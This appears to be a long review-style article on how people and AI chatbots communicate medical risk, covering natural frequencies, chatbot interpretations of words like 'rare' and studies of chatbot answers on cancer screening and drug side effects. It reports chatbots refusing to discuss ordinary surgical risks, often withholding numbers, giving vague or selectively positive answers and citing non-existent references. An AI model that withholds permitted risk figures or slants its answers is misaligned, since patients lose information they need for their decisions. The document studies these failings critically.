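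Researchers disagree about how much natural frequencies help patients. In *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results*, Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016) point out that natural frequencies had helped at most a fifth of people in samples of patients and health service users. Only one study had found a substantial benefit, which they attribute to how that study scored its answers. In their own experiment with online participants, natural frequencies sometimes led people to judgements that conflicted with the correct one, and probabilities did so less often.

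McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer replied that this criticism relied on a single task and a crude scoring rule. The rule counted some well-known errors, such as looking only at the sensitivity, as signs of understanding. When they applied it to 21 other problems, the results for 19 did not support the critics' conclusion. The reply weakens the claim that counts do harm, but the average of 24% in the meta-analysis suggests that most patients can't work out a positive predictive value from counts.

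### Giving the answer as well as the counts

Most of this research measured whether people could calculate an answer from its ingredients. A medical AI assistant can do the calculation for them:

"About 9 in 100 people with a positive result have the disease. Of 1,000 people like you who take this test, 98 test positive. Of those, 9 have the disease and 89 do not."

The patient only has to read the answer and see why it is so low, without deciding which numbers matter, resisting the urge to convert them, or adding and dividing. The counts are still useful, because someone who has heard that a test "detects 90% of cases" may not believe a bare figure of 9%. They also let her doctor check the reasoning.

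A result from 1995 shows why an assistant shouldn't give patients only the counts and leave them to work out the risk. In the short version of a mammography problem, students read that 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and that 8 of every 1,000 both have breast cancer and test positive. They then had to fill in how many of the women who test positive have cancer. Only 43% gave the correct answer, 8 out of 103, even though both numbers were in the text.

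The order of the numbers may matter too. *You (might) have cancer*, a University of Munich article about how doctors explain test results, reports that only 10% of participants could work out the answer from the usual presentation. Those who could took considerably longer than with an alternative that starts with the number of people who test positive. A patient with a positive result also starts there, because she already knows she is in that group.

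People may also find it easier to divide up cases than to state a probability. In *Improving Public Interpretation of Probabilistic Test Results*, Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues studied women interested in prenatal testing. The women misjudged the probability that a fetus with a given test result had an anomaly, but whatever their numeracy, they correctly divided the cases into those for and against an anomaly. This gives some support for writing "9 have the disease and 89 do not" beside the overall figure.

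An assistant that states the answer must also base it on the right group of people. In the 1990s a colleague of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer visited 20 German public health centres as a client at low risk of HIV and asked what a positive test would mean. Fifteen of the 20 counsellors told him it would be 99.9% or 100% certain that he was infected. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer suggest telling such a man to think of 10,000 heterosexual men like himself. One has the virus and tests positive, and one of the others also tests positive, so if he tested positive, his chance of being infected would be about 50%. For a man at higher risk, the same result would mean a much higher chance of infection.

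Changing the prevalence alone may not be enough to adapt the counts to a different population. Lewis and Keren argued that sensitivity and false-positive rates stay fairly stable across populations, which would make percentages easier to reuse. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that these rates often vary with prevalence. Mammography, for example, misses a larger share of cancers in younger women, who are also less likely to have breast cancer. A chatbot that combines the prevalence for a 40-year-old with the sensitivity for a 60-year-old will produce clear, convincing counts that are wrong for both ages.

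The experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, Weber and colleagues, and Schulz and colleagues tested whether people could calculate the answer. Most participants failed, which is a good reason to state the answer for patients. The experiments did not test whether patients understand a stated answer better when the counts accompany it, and success rates on calculation problems can't show whether the counts increase a patient's trust in a surprisingly low figure. Navarrete, Correia and colleagues, in *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, note that few studies of this kind of reasoning address practical questions such as what a positive cancer test means for the person who gets it.

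## What do language models mean by "rare" and "common"?

When a patient copies a line from a leaflet into a chat and asks what "rare" means there, the chatbot has to turn a word into a number. At other times it has a number, such as 2.5%, and can either give it to the patient or choose a word for it. Researchers have tested language models on turning words into numbers and numbers into words, and an answer that is wrong in one task can be sensible in the other.

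When a chatbot explains a word in a European leaflet, the official definition is the correct answer. "Rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%, so explaining it as 4% is an error, even if most people would give a similar number. A chatbot choosing its own words may communicate better by using them in their everyday sense, because most patients would take "common", the official word for 2.5%, to mean a much higher risk.

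Calling a 2.5% risk "rare" still won't communicate it well. Patients take even "rare" to mean about 10% on average, which is four times the actual risk. A patient who reads "common" in the leaflet and "rare" in the chat may also conclude that one of them is wrong.

### Four chatbots and ten words

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how chatbots explain words like "rare" and "common". In March 2025, the researchers sent simulated patient questions about ten such terms to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions were about a mild condition and others about a severe one, and some used anxious language. The researchers expected the models to interpret the terms as lay people do, because models learn from text that people have written.

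In their first experiment, they asked the questions as an ordinary patient might and counted how often the answer contained no number. In the second, they changed the hidden system prompt to require a single probability. The table shows the numbers from the second experiment for mild conditions and calm wording. It also shows the European frequency bands and patients' average interpretations from the 2021 review of studies with lay people.

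| Term | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model | Patients' average | European band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% | 10% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Uncommon | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% | 18% | 0.1–1% |
| Unlikely | 19.2% | 18.0–20.5% | 18% | none |
| Possible | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% | 43% | none |
| Common | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% | 59% | 1–10% |
| Usual | 42.0% | 15.1–52.5% | 75% | none |
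| Very common | 64.8% | 41.8–80.0% | 60% | 10% or more |
| Likely | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% | 72% | none |
| Probable | 69.5% | 63.0–75.0% | 70% | none |
| Very likely | 82.2% | 77.0–90.0% | 84% | none |

The models' average estimate for a "rare" event was 4.2%, 42 times the top of the European band for that word. Their average for "common" was more than three times the top of its band. The researchers asked for a single probability, so these figures are average estimates, not the upper limits that Vanderbilt Health's summary of the study describes ("up to 4%").

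Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' interpretations were closer to lay people's than to the regulators'. For "rare", this depends on the measure used. In percentage points, the models' 4.2% is slightly nearer to the official maximum of 0.1% than to patients' 10%. In relative terms, it is much nearer to the patients' figure, which is only 2.4 times as high. The relative comparison makes more sense for small risks, because a drug that harms 1 in 1,000 users is very different from one that harms 1 in 24.

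The average for "common" combines estimates that differed as much as fourfold. Gemini's 65.5% was even higher than the patients' average, while Claude's 16.5% was much nearer to the official limit of 10%. But Claude also put "uncommon" at 15.0% and "usual" at 15.1%, so a patient who asked it about an "uncommon" side effect and a "common" one would have learned that they were about equally frequent.

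Each model's answers varied much less than answers from different patients do. Gemini answered exactly 20% for "unlikely" every time, whereas individuals' answers in the 2021 review ranged from 0% to 85%. A patient who uses only one chatbot might therefore mistake its number for an established definition, not knowing that another chatbot could give a different one.

Anxious wording or a severe condition also changed the models' numbers by a statistically significant amount for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. The changes may have been small, since even a slight shift is statistically significant when a model otherwise gives the same answer each time. Even so, the meaning of a word in a leaflet should not depend on how anxious the reader is.

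### When the chatbots gave no number

Jackson and colleagues sent each model 800 questions. In the first experiment, which did not require models to give a number, most answers didn't contain one. The researchers call the share of answers without a number the abstention rate.

| Model | All questions | Severe conditions | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
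| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

The odds that a model gave no number were 3.25 times as high for severe conditions (95% confidence interval 2.46 to 4.30) and 4.63 times as high for anxiously worded questions (3.47 to 6.19). These odds ratios make the change sound larger than it was for some models. If half the questions were anxious, as the study's confidence intervals imply, Claude gave no number in about 19% of its answers to calm questions and 43% to anxious ones, while ChatGPT's rate rose only from about 89% to 99% because it was already close to 100%.

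Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read, by 3.7 points on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs roughly from 0 to 100. Severe conditions made them 15% longer and 2 points easier to read. Jackson and colleagues suggest this could be a strength if chatbots are adapting to the patient. That seems generous when the patient has asked what a word means and the longer answer is less likely to explain it.

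A chatbot can have good reason to give no number, because "rare" has no fixed meaning outside a leaflet and a figure of 4.2% may mislead a patient more than no figure would. The abstention rate also counts all answers without a number the same way, whether they avoid the question or sensibly refer the patient to the figures in her leaflet. But when the word comes from a European leaflet, a chatbot can do better by giving the official range.

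### How far a wrong explanation can mislead

Suppose a leaflet describes a reaction as "rare", and it affects 0.05% of users, or 5 in 10,000. If a chatbot tells a patient that "rare" means 4.2%, the patient will expect the reaction to affect 420 in 10,000, which is 84 times the true figure. Grok's average answer would overstate the risk 32-fold, and Gemini's would overstate it 120-fold. The top of the official band for "rare", 0.1%, would overstate it only twofold.

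The chatbot's answer could still have been closer to the truth than the patient's own guess. If she had guessed 10%, the average answer among patients, she would have overstated the risk 200-fold. But she would have known that she was guessing. She has less reason to doubt a precise number from the chatbot, because she asked it for the real meaning.

If her doctor said "rare" in conversation, 4.2% is harder to call an error, because the doctor may not have had the leaflet's scale in mind. The chatbot can't know what the doctor meant, but it can look up the useful figure, which is how often the drug causes the reaction.

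Newer models have replaced all four that Jackson and colleagues tested, and nobody seems to have published a retest with the same questions. The most similar study is a conference poster by van der Zanden, Slikkerveer and colleagues, *Performance of ChatGPT-4o vs ChatGPT-5.2 in summarizing adverse drug reactions*. They told both models to use only a Dutch national drug database, and to list the side effects of 30 heart and circulation drugs as "common" (1% to 10%) or "very common" (over 10%). They repeated this five times for each drug.

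ChatGPT-4o produced a list without mistakes in 61 of 150 attempts, and ChatGPT-5.2 did so in 140. On average, the older model missed 23% of the side effects and the newer one missed 2.5%. The newer model added no false side effects, but for 8 of the 30 drugs it made a mistake in at least one of the five attempts.

In this test, the model chose words for hospital pharmacists, who know the official definitions, and the prompt supplied those definitions. The result therefore doesn't show what ChatGPT-5.2 would tell a patient who asks what "common" means, but it does show that a newer model can apply the regulators' meaning quite reliably when it has the definition and a good source.

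### Words without an official definition

In other studies, researchers have asked models to put numbers on words such as "likely" and "possible". Medical regulators haven't defined these words, so researchers can only compare a model's answers with people's.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal published one such study in the journal *npj Complexity*. Ballon reports in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from Kejriwal's institute, that they tested 17 phrases on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several Llama models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0. The phrases appeared in dozens of scenarios, including short sentences, longer passages and Chinese translations. For 13 of the 17, the models' numbers differed significantly from people's. Models and people agreed closely on phrases near the extremes, such as "almost certain", and least on those in the middle. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*,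 Kejriwal (2026) gives the example that a model might use "likely" for 80% while a reader assumes about 65%.

GPT-3.5's answers were closer to people's than those of the more advanced GPT-4 on several phrases. Even replacing "they" with "he" or "she" in a sentence made the models' answers vary less from one scenario to another, and for some phrases the answers hardly varied at all.

The 15-point gap for "likely" depends partly on who is asked. Patients in the 2021 review put "likely" at 72% on average, and the four chatbots in the study by Jackson and colleagues put it at 69%, so there is little sign that patients and chatbots interpret the word differently. Their estimates for "probable" are even closer.

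Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". "Rare" and "common" were not among them, and the questions had no medical context. The researchers asked each model ten times to give each expression a whole number from 0 to 100, then compared the averages with a 1990 summary of 20 studies of people.

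The models generally put the expressions in the same order as people, and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. They placed "likely" and "unlikely" about 5 points higher on average. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

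People also disagree about what "possible" means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Petridis and colleagues note that people tend to split into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50. Some take the word to mean only that something could happen, others that it might well happen. The models' average of 51 matches the second group, although the prompt may have influenced this by describing 50 as "equally likely to happen or not". In the medical questions of Jackson and colleagues, the models' average for "possible" was 30%, below the patients' average, so developers can't assume that the word always indicates a higher probability from a chatbot than from a patient.

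Petridis and colleagues warn that the higher numbers could falsely reassure patients. If a model calls a side effect "unlikely" and readers take the word to mean a lower probability than the model does, they will underestimate the risk. The concern is reasonable in principle, but the medical data give it little support, since chatbots put "unlikely" at 19% and patients put it at 18%. For side effects, the bigger problem is that both numbers are far above most of the risks in a leaflet.

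Asking the models to explain their answers made each model's answers more consistent for most words, but it increased the differences between models and did not make their answers match people's. It also caused some odd errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and in one explanation put "impossible" at 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the question.

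The number a model assigns to a word may also depend on the rest of the sentence. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested ten earlier models on statements in which a speaker expresses how confident they are. As Petridis and colleagues describe the results, models gave the same word a higher number when they rated the statement as true. People did this too, but much less. If a patient asks a model how sure her doctor was in saying that a drug is "unlikely" to cause hair loss, the answer could reflect the model's own estimate of that risk.

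### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models choose words the same way they interpret them. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word or phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10 points. Each model did this 150 times.

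A model that ignored the question and always produced 50 would be off by 25 points on average, so a useful model must do better. No model can be expected to reach zero error, because it uses a limited set of words and numbers. If its answers take k evenly spaced values, each value covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide. The numbers in that stretch are on average a quarter of its width from the middle, so the minimum average error is 25/k. The table shows some of the results.

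| Model | Different numbers given | Minimum error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The large models were fairly consistent, but four small ones did worse than if they had always answered 50. Size seems to matter more than age. GPT-5 had an error of 4.6 points, while the newer GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano had errors of 9.0 and 26.8. A company that runs its health chatbot on a small model to save money may therefore get much less reliable wording.

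A low error shows that a model converts consistently between numbers and words, but not that patients would understand the words in the same way. The same error also matters more for small risks. An error of 5 points hardly matters for a 60% chance of recovery. But if a model described a risk of 0.05% as "very unlikely" and then converted "very unlikely" to 5%, the error would also be about 5 points, close to GPT-5.5's average, even though the risk would be overstated a hundredfold. The experiment could not detect such mistakes because it used only whole numbers.

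### Choosing words for predicted risks

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the choice of words. In its scenario, a hospital or weather service uses one program to predict a risk and a language model to describe the prediction. The language model received each prediction as 100 simulated estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. It had to choose one term for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was, each from a fixed list of seven.

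The researchers created 100 sets of predictions by combining ten levels of risk, from 5% to 95%, with ten amounts of data behind the prediction. They presented each set in six contexts, including a cancer diagnosis, a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller, a flood and a restaurant recommendation. They tested nine models, six of which were small models that anyone can download. The most capable was GPT-5.4.

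The study's consistency score is the share of a model's answers that match when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1, and five other models scored above 0.8 for likelihood.

The calibration score is harder to interpret. It measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher risks, judged only by that model's own choices. Suppose a model calls risks of 5% and 35% "unlikely" and a risk of 25% "likely". The researchers compare each "unlikely" risk with each "likely" one. The 5% risk is correctly below the 25% risk, but the 35% risk is not, so one of two comparisons is right and the score is 0.5. If the model has not used all seven words, they then lower the score by multiplying it by log(number of words used) ÷ log(7). This model used two words, so the multiplier is 0.36 and the final score is 0.18.

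A model can therefore score low without contradicting itself. If it called every risk below 50% "unlikely" and every risk above 50% "likely", it would be consistent but would score only 0.36. A high score also doesn't guarantee sensible wording. A model could call a 35% risk "exceptionally unlikely" and still get a perfect score, provided it used the other six words in the right order for the higher risks.

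For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, two Qwen models scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other six scored between 0.18 and 0.57. "Consistent but miscalibrated" therefore fairly describes most of the small models, but not GPT-5.4's descriptions of likelihood. The researchers also compared the models' words with the numerical ranges experts have set for them, partly for climate reports. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, while those of the other models in this comparison were off by 24 to 41. This comparison is a better test than the main score, although patients may understand the words differently from experts.

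All the models did worse at describing how certain a prediction was. They mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how much data the prediction was based on, and none scored above 0.40. When the researchers scored the answers against the spread of the estimates instead of the amount of data, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. A reader of the list can see the spread rather than the amount of data, so the original scores probably understate the models' ability.

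The researchers repeated the experiment with the exact risk and amount of data in the prompt, so that models didn't have to work them out from a list of 100 numbers. No model's calibration or consistency improved, and several small models did slightly worse. The only benefit was that scores varied less between topics, such as cancer and restaurants.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty lies in putting numbers into words rather than in the statistics. This is convincing for the small models' descriptions of likelihood, but less so for certainty, because each prompt contained only one prediction. Neither a model nor a person could work out from a single prompt whether the researchers count the equivalent of 450 cases as a lot of support for a prediction.

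The lowest risk in the experiment was 5%, which is in the European "common" band, so the results can't show how models describe the "uncommon" and "rare" side effects that fill much of a leaflet. The models also had to choose a word from a fixed list and could not give the number. They may leave out numbers even without this restriction. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews (2026) found that ChatGPT dropped every percentage from research papers when they asked it to explain the risks to an average patient.

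Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether the words GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use for confidence in their own answers predict when those answers are right. They gave each word the number that people attach to it, then checked whether answers with higher numbers were more often correct. The words predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. If a chatbot writes "this is probably a side effect of your tablets", a patient shouldn't read that as a 70% chance that it is right.

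### Why models learn everyday meanings

A language model learns by predicting text, so it picks up the meaning of "rare" from how people use the word, and few of those uses concern drug regulation. Journalists, novelists and patients on internet forums write about rare birds, rare mistakes and rare side effects without a scale in mind. If someone asks a model what percentage "rare" means, an answer such as 5% fits most of that text better than 0.05%.

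Several results are consistent with this explanation. Petridis and colleagues found that nearly all their models ranked the expressions as people do, regardless of size or maker, which suggests that the models learned the ranking from shared text. Kejriwal suggests that models average over conflicting uses of a word. That could explain why a chatbot keeps giving a middling number for a word that people interpret very differently. But nobody in these studies trained models on different texts and compared the results, so the explanation remains an inference. It also can't easily account for Claude's 15.1% for "usual", which matches neither patients nor regulators.

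The regulators' definitions are very probably in the models' training data too, since leaflets and guidelines are public. The four chatbots may therefore have learned the official meaning of "rare" but given the everyday one because the question didn't specify which was meant. ChatGPT-5.2 did better with definitions in the prompt, which fits this explanation, although it was also a newer model. If the explanation is right, developers can correct much of the error by instructing the chatbot to use the regulators' meanings for frequency words in European leaflets.

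Such an instruction would not help a chatbot choose words for patients, who don't know the official scale. Kejriwal recommends that a system ask what a person means by a vague word, or at least show its interpretation. A doctor who asks a chatbot to polish a message saying that side effects are "unlikely" can tell it "1 or 2 percent", but a patient who asks what "unlikely" means in that message doesn't know what number the doctor had in mind.

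## Do chatbots give patients the numbers they need?

A patient who asks a chatbot whether to have a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, needs to know how many women like her avoid dying of the disease because of screening. She also needs to know how many get false alarms or treatment for a tumour that would never have harmed them, how good the evidence is, and what a positive result would mean. Some researchers have scored whether chatbots' answers contain this information, and others have checked whether the figures are correct. An answer can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, an answer with invented figures can still score well for completeness.

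### How researchers score an answer

*MAPPinfo* (Kasper, Lühnen and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist of the same name, based on a German guideline for evidence-based health information. Four of its 19 items require adequate figures for the natural course of the disease (or the disease's prevalence, if the text is about a test), the benefits, the harms and the accuracy of the test. These four count twice because they concern both content and presentation. A text also scores points for naming its authors, funding and sources, for explaining that statistics can't predict what will happen to one person, and for describing outcomes as both gains and losses.

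Kasper and colleagues report good agreement between raters and a correlation of 0.89 with a fuller scale. A high correlation was to be expected, because the fuller scale consisted of the same checklist plus five items about how the material was made. *Mapping the quality of Norwegian health information* explains that MAPPinfo raters judge only the text and don't have to consult other sources. A high score therefore doesn't normally show that a chatbot's numbers are right.

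In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) used MAPPinfo alongside a new checklist, ebmNucleus, which leaves out items that hardly suit a chatbot, such as authorship and graphics. In ebmNucleus, 18 of the 27 points are for six things a patient needs for a decision: the benefits and harms that matter to patients, figures for the benefits, figures for the harms, the reference class of each probability, the quality of the evidence, and the meaning of a test result. An answer gets all three points for the meaning of a test result only if it gives the positive predictive value. It gets none if it mentions no limits of the test, or only that the test can miss cancers. For both checklists, the raters compared the content with summaries of the best evidence from 2022, so the scores in this study also depended on correctness.

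### 2,160 questions about cancer screening

In June and July 2024, Rebitschek and colleagues sent questions about mammography and the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Gemini (1.5 Flash) and Le Chat (Mistral Large). They wrote each question at three levels of "informedness", meaning how much the wording reflected what a patient needs to know.

| Information needed | Low | Moderate | High |
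|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms | asks for guidance | asks for consequences | asks for benefits and harms |
| Meaning of a probability | asks for the chance | asks for an explanation | asks for reference conditions |
| Size of the benefit | asks for the advantage | asks for a probability | asks for an absolute effect |
| Size of the harm | asks for the disadvantage | asks for a probability | asks for an absolute effect |
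| Quality of the evidence | asks for an estimate | asks about reliability | asks about study quality |
| Meaning of a positive test | asks what it means | asks for the positive predictive value | supplies information for working it out |

The researchers used 36 prompts, covering six questions at three levels for each of two tests. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they sent every prompt to each of the three models 20 times, for a total of 2,160 queries.

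More informed prompts produced much better answers. How informed the prompt was accounted for 75% of the variation in ebmNucleus scores that the other factors did not explain, and 19% for MAPPinfo scores. Part of this effect comes from the study design, because the most informed prompts included requests for the same information that earns points on ebmNucleus. Still, the models could evidently provide more of this information than they gave in reply to a vague question.

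Even with the most informed prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the available points, and Le Chat did only somewhat better. In *Noch ein langer Weg*, a summary for German doctors, Wilhelm and Rebitschek (2026) report that the models hardly ever gave specific figures for benefits and harms, and almost never mentioned sources, the state of the evidence or uncertainty. Many answers were vague or selectively positive, even in response to questions about specific benefits and harms.

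The exact scores are less certain than the pattern because pairs of raters agreed only moderately on MAPPinfo (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) and slightly less on ebmNucleus (0.38). A third rater settled their disagreements.

### What 300 laypeople got

In October 2024, Rebitschek and colleagues recruited 300 adults who roughly matched the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each to one of the same three models. Participants chose breast or prostate cancer screening as their topic and could send up to four prompts in one conversation. They sent three prompts on average, with a median length of seven words.

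Without any help, participants received answers that earned about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. The instructions partly explain the lower ebmNucleus score. They asked participants to find out about screening in general, and such a broad question tends to get an answer that covers several methods with few figures for each. Rebitschek and colleagues estimate that this affected 18 of the 27 points in ebmNucleus but only 8 of the 38 in MAPPinfo. Participants also had no real decision to make and finished the whole survey in about five minutes, so a woman deciding whether to accept a screening invitation might ask more.

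Half of the participants first read a reminder to consider the "OARS rule", which said that they needed to know their "Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and how Steady they are to happen". The reminder slightly improved the answers from all three models. It accounted for 5% of the variation in MAPPinfo scores and 4% in ebmNucleus scores, and lengthened the average prompt from 7.3 to 8.2 words. Its wording may be part of the problem, since few people would take "how Steady they are to happen" as a cue to ask how many people out of 1,000 are affected. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that companies could also build such a rule into a chatbot's hidden instructions, which would help patients who ignore reminders.

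Among participants who did not see the reminder, those with more education or more experience with chatbots got better answers, but those who often used chatbots for health information got worse ones. The reason is unclear from the study. In *Study Protocol for a Two-Phase Randomized Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Rebitschek and Wilhelm (2024) had predicted that people under 30 would do no better than older participants, and age made no clear difference.

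Official cancer screening materials also score low, so a chatbot's low score doesn't mean that patients would learn more elsewhere. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* (Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues, 2026) applied MAPPinfo to 182 official websites and brochures from 26 countries. The average score was 25.7%, and only 16 reached 50%. Just 15.4% of the materials adequately presented the benefits of screening, 13.2% the harms and 14.8% the accuracy of the test.

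These results show that a chatbot could find an official web page, summarise it faithfully and still have no figures to give the patient. They can't be used to rank chatbots against official websites, because Kerschner and colleagues gave the numerical items double weight, which Rebitschek and colleagues apparently did not, and included cervical and bowel cancer.

### What tests of newer models show

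Companies have since replaced the models that Rebitschek and colleagues tested. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 22 questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery in late May 2026, with web search off. The chatbots included ones labelled ChatGPT-5.5-thinking and Gemini-3.5-flash. Of the 110 answers, 107 received the top mark for agreement with medical guidelines.

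This is a good result, but it tells us little about risk figures, because none of the questions were about how likely an outcome was. One was about when doctors consider repairing an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen, but none were about how many patients die after the repair or without it. The answers also gave patients little help in judging the evidence. On a four-point scale for showing authorship, sources, disclosures and dates, the five chatbots averaged between 0.09 and 1.

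Turning on web search might improve a chatbot's sourcing, but Rebitschek and colleagues caution that web access doesn't by itself make a chatbot follow the standards for presenting evidence.

For *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026) gave 20 prompts about jaw surgery to ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025. Half of the prompts asked about a risk, in the form "Tell me about the risk of numbness". The chatbots' average accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5. Gemini scored lowest because it refused to discuss three risks, including swelling and bruising, and each refusal received the minimum mark of 1. Without these refusals, its average would have been about 4.6, the same as Copilot's. Its main fault was therefore leaving out ordinary risks, much as the chatbots tested by Jackson and colleagues left out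 numbers when asked what risk words mean. The marks were for whole answers, so they don't show whether a particular figure was correct or whether an answer contained any figures.

In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers judged nearly half of the chatbots' answers to be problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). But they had chosen topics prone to misinformation, such as alternatives to chemotherapy, and worded some questions as a person who already believed a false claim might. The audit therefore tested how chatbots answer loaded questions, and its failure rate doesn't apply to a neutral question about how often a drug causes a rash.

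### Are the figures correct?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers at the drug company Sanofi, compared chatbots' figures with reference data in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*. In late 2023, they put 21 questions about how common four diseases are in the United States to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. They asked each question twice, on different days, and accepted answers within 10% of the reference figure.

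| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| Google Bard | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 19 | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT-3.5 was the least accurate by the study's measure, with 45% of its 42 responses correct, compared with 76% for ChatGPT-4. But it also gave the fewest wrong figures, because it often gave no figure at all. When it did give one, it was right 73% of the time, close to ChatGPT-4's 78%. An accuracy score that counts missing and wrong figures alike hides this difference, which matters to a patient who would act on a wrong figure.

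The models did worse on the two rare diseases than on high blood pressure and diabetes, although the gap was clear only for ChatGPT-3.5 (15% versus 73%). Even ChatGPT-4's figures were consistent between the two days for only 71% of the questions.

Bard supplied 65 different references, 9 of which did not exist. ChatGPT-4's references were all real, but only about half of its citations led to the information needed to answer the question, so a working link is weak evidence for the figure next to it.

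Faulty references may have become less frequent. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), a test of how well chatbots find medical studies, reports error rates of 0.2% for Gemini, 1.5% for ChatGPT and 5.9% for Claude. The two studies counted errors differently, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The chatbots in the later study were more likely to find large studies than small ones. That may suit a patient who wants a reliable estimate of a benefit, but early reports of an uncommon harm can come from small studies.

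A model's memory can also be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, and the models scored higher against the old answers than the new ones. The questions were about overall verdicts rather than percentages, but a remembered side-effect rate could become outdated in the same way when a larger trial appears.

Models are much more accurate when they don't have to rely on memory. When Zhu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 documents containing the reference data, its accuracy rose to 89.5%. Calculation seems to be a smaller problem than finding the data. Salzmann, Ramadanov and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are comparable with commonly used statistical software*, gave GPT-5.1 the data from two published meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, and found that it could match standard software.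 *Agreement between ChatGPT and human-derived multilevel meta-analyses* also found that ChatGPT's results agreed closely with those of statisticians for most outcomes. A chatbot given the right trial data can probably calculate an absolute risk reduction correctly.

There is little evidence on whether chatbots give patients the figures they most often need, the frequencies of side effects. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a 2026 review, found only five studies that directly assessed whether AI-generated information about medicines was correct. They covered topics such as doses, drug safety in kidney disease and discharge summaries.

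*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared answers from Copilot and Gemini with a reference set of statements about cancer drugs. The answers were mostly accurate, but a typical Copilot answer contained only 61% of the relevant information, and a typical Gemini answer 74%. A patient can therefore read an accurate answer and still not learn about a side effect that matters to her.

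### A model's probabilities are not a patient's

A developer can't read a patient's risk directly from a language model's probabilities, because these are the probabilities of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), not of medical events. Suppose an answer begins "Of 100 people who take this drug, the number who get a rash is", and the model gives "3" a probability of 80%. If the model chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "3" next about 80% of the time. The 80% is neither the share of patients who get a rash nor the chance that 3 in 100 is the correct figure. If the model might also write "three", the probability is split between two tokens that describe the same risk. A false figure that many websites repeat can also have a high token probability.

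Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether token probabilities could serve as estimates of how likely a patient is to have a disease. They gave two open models the test results and vital signs of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Their estimate was the probability of the "yes" token relative to the "no" token.

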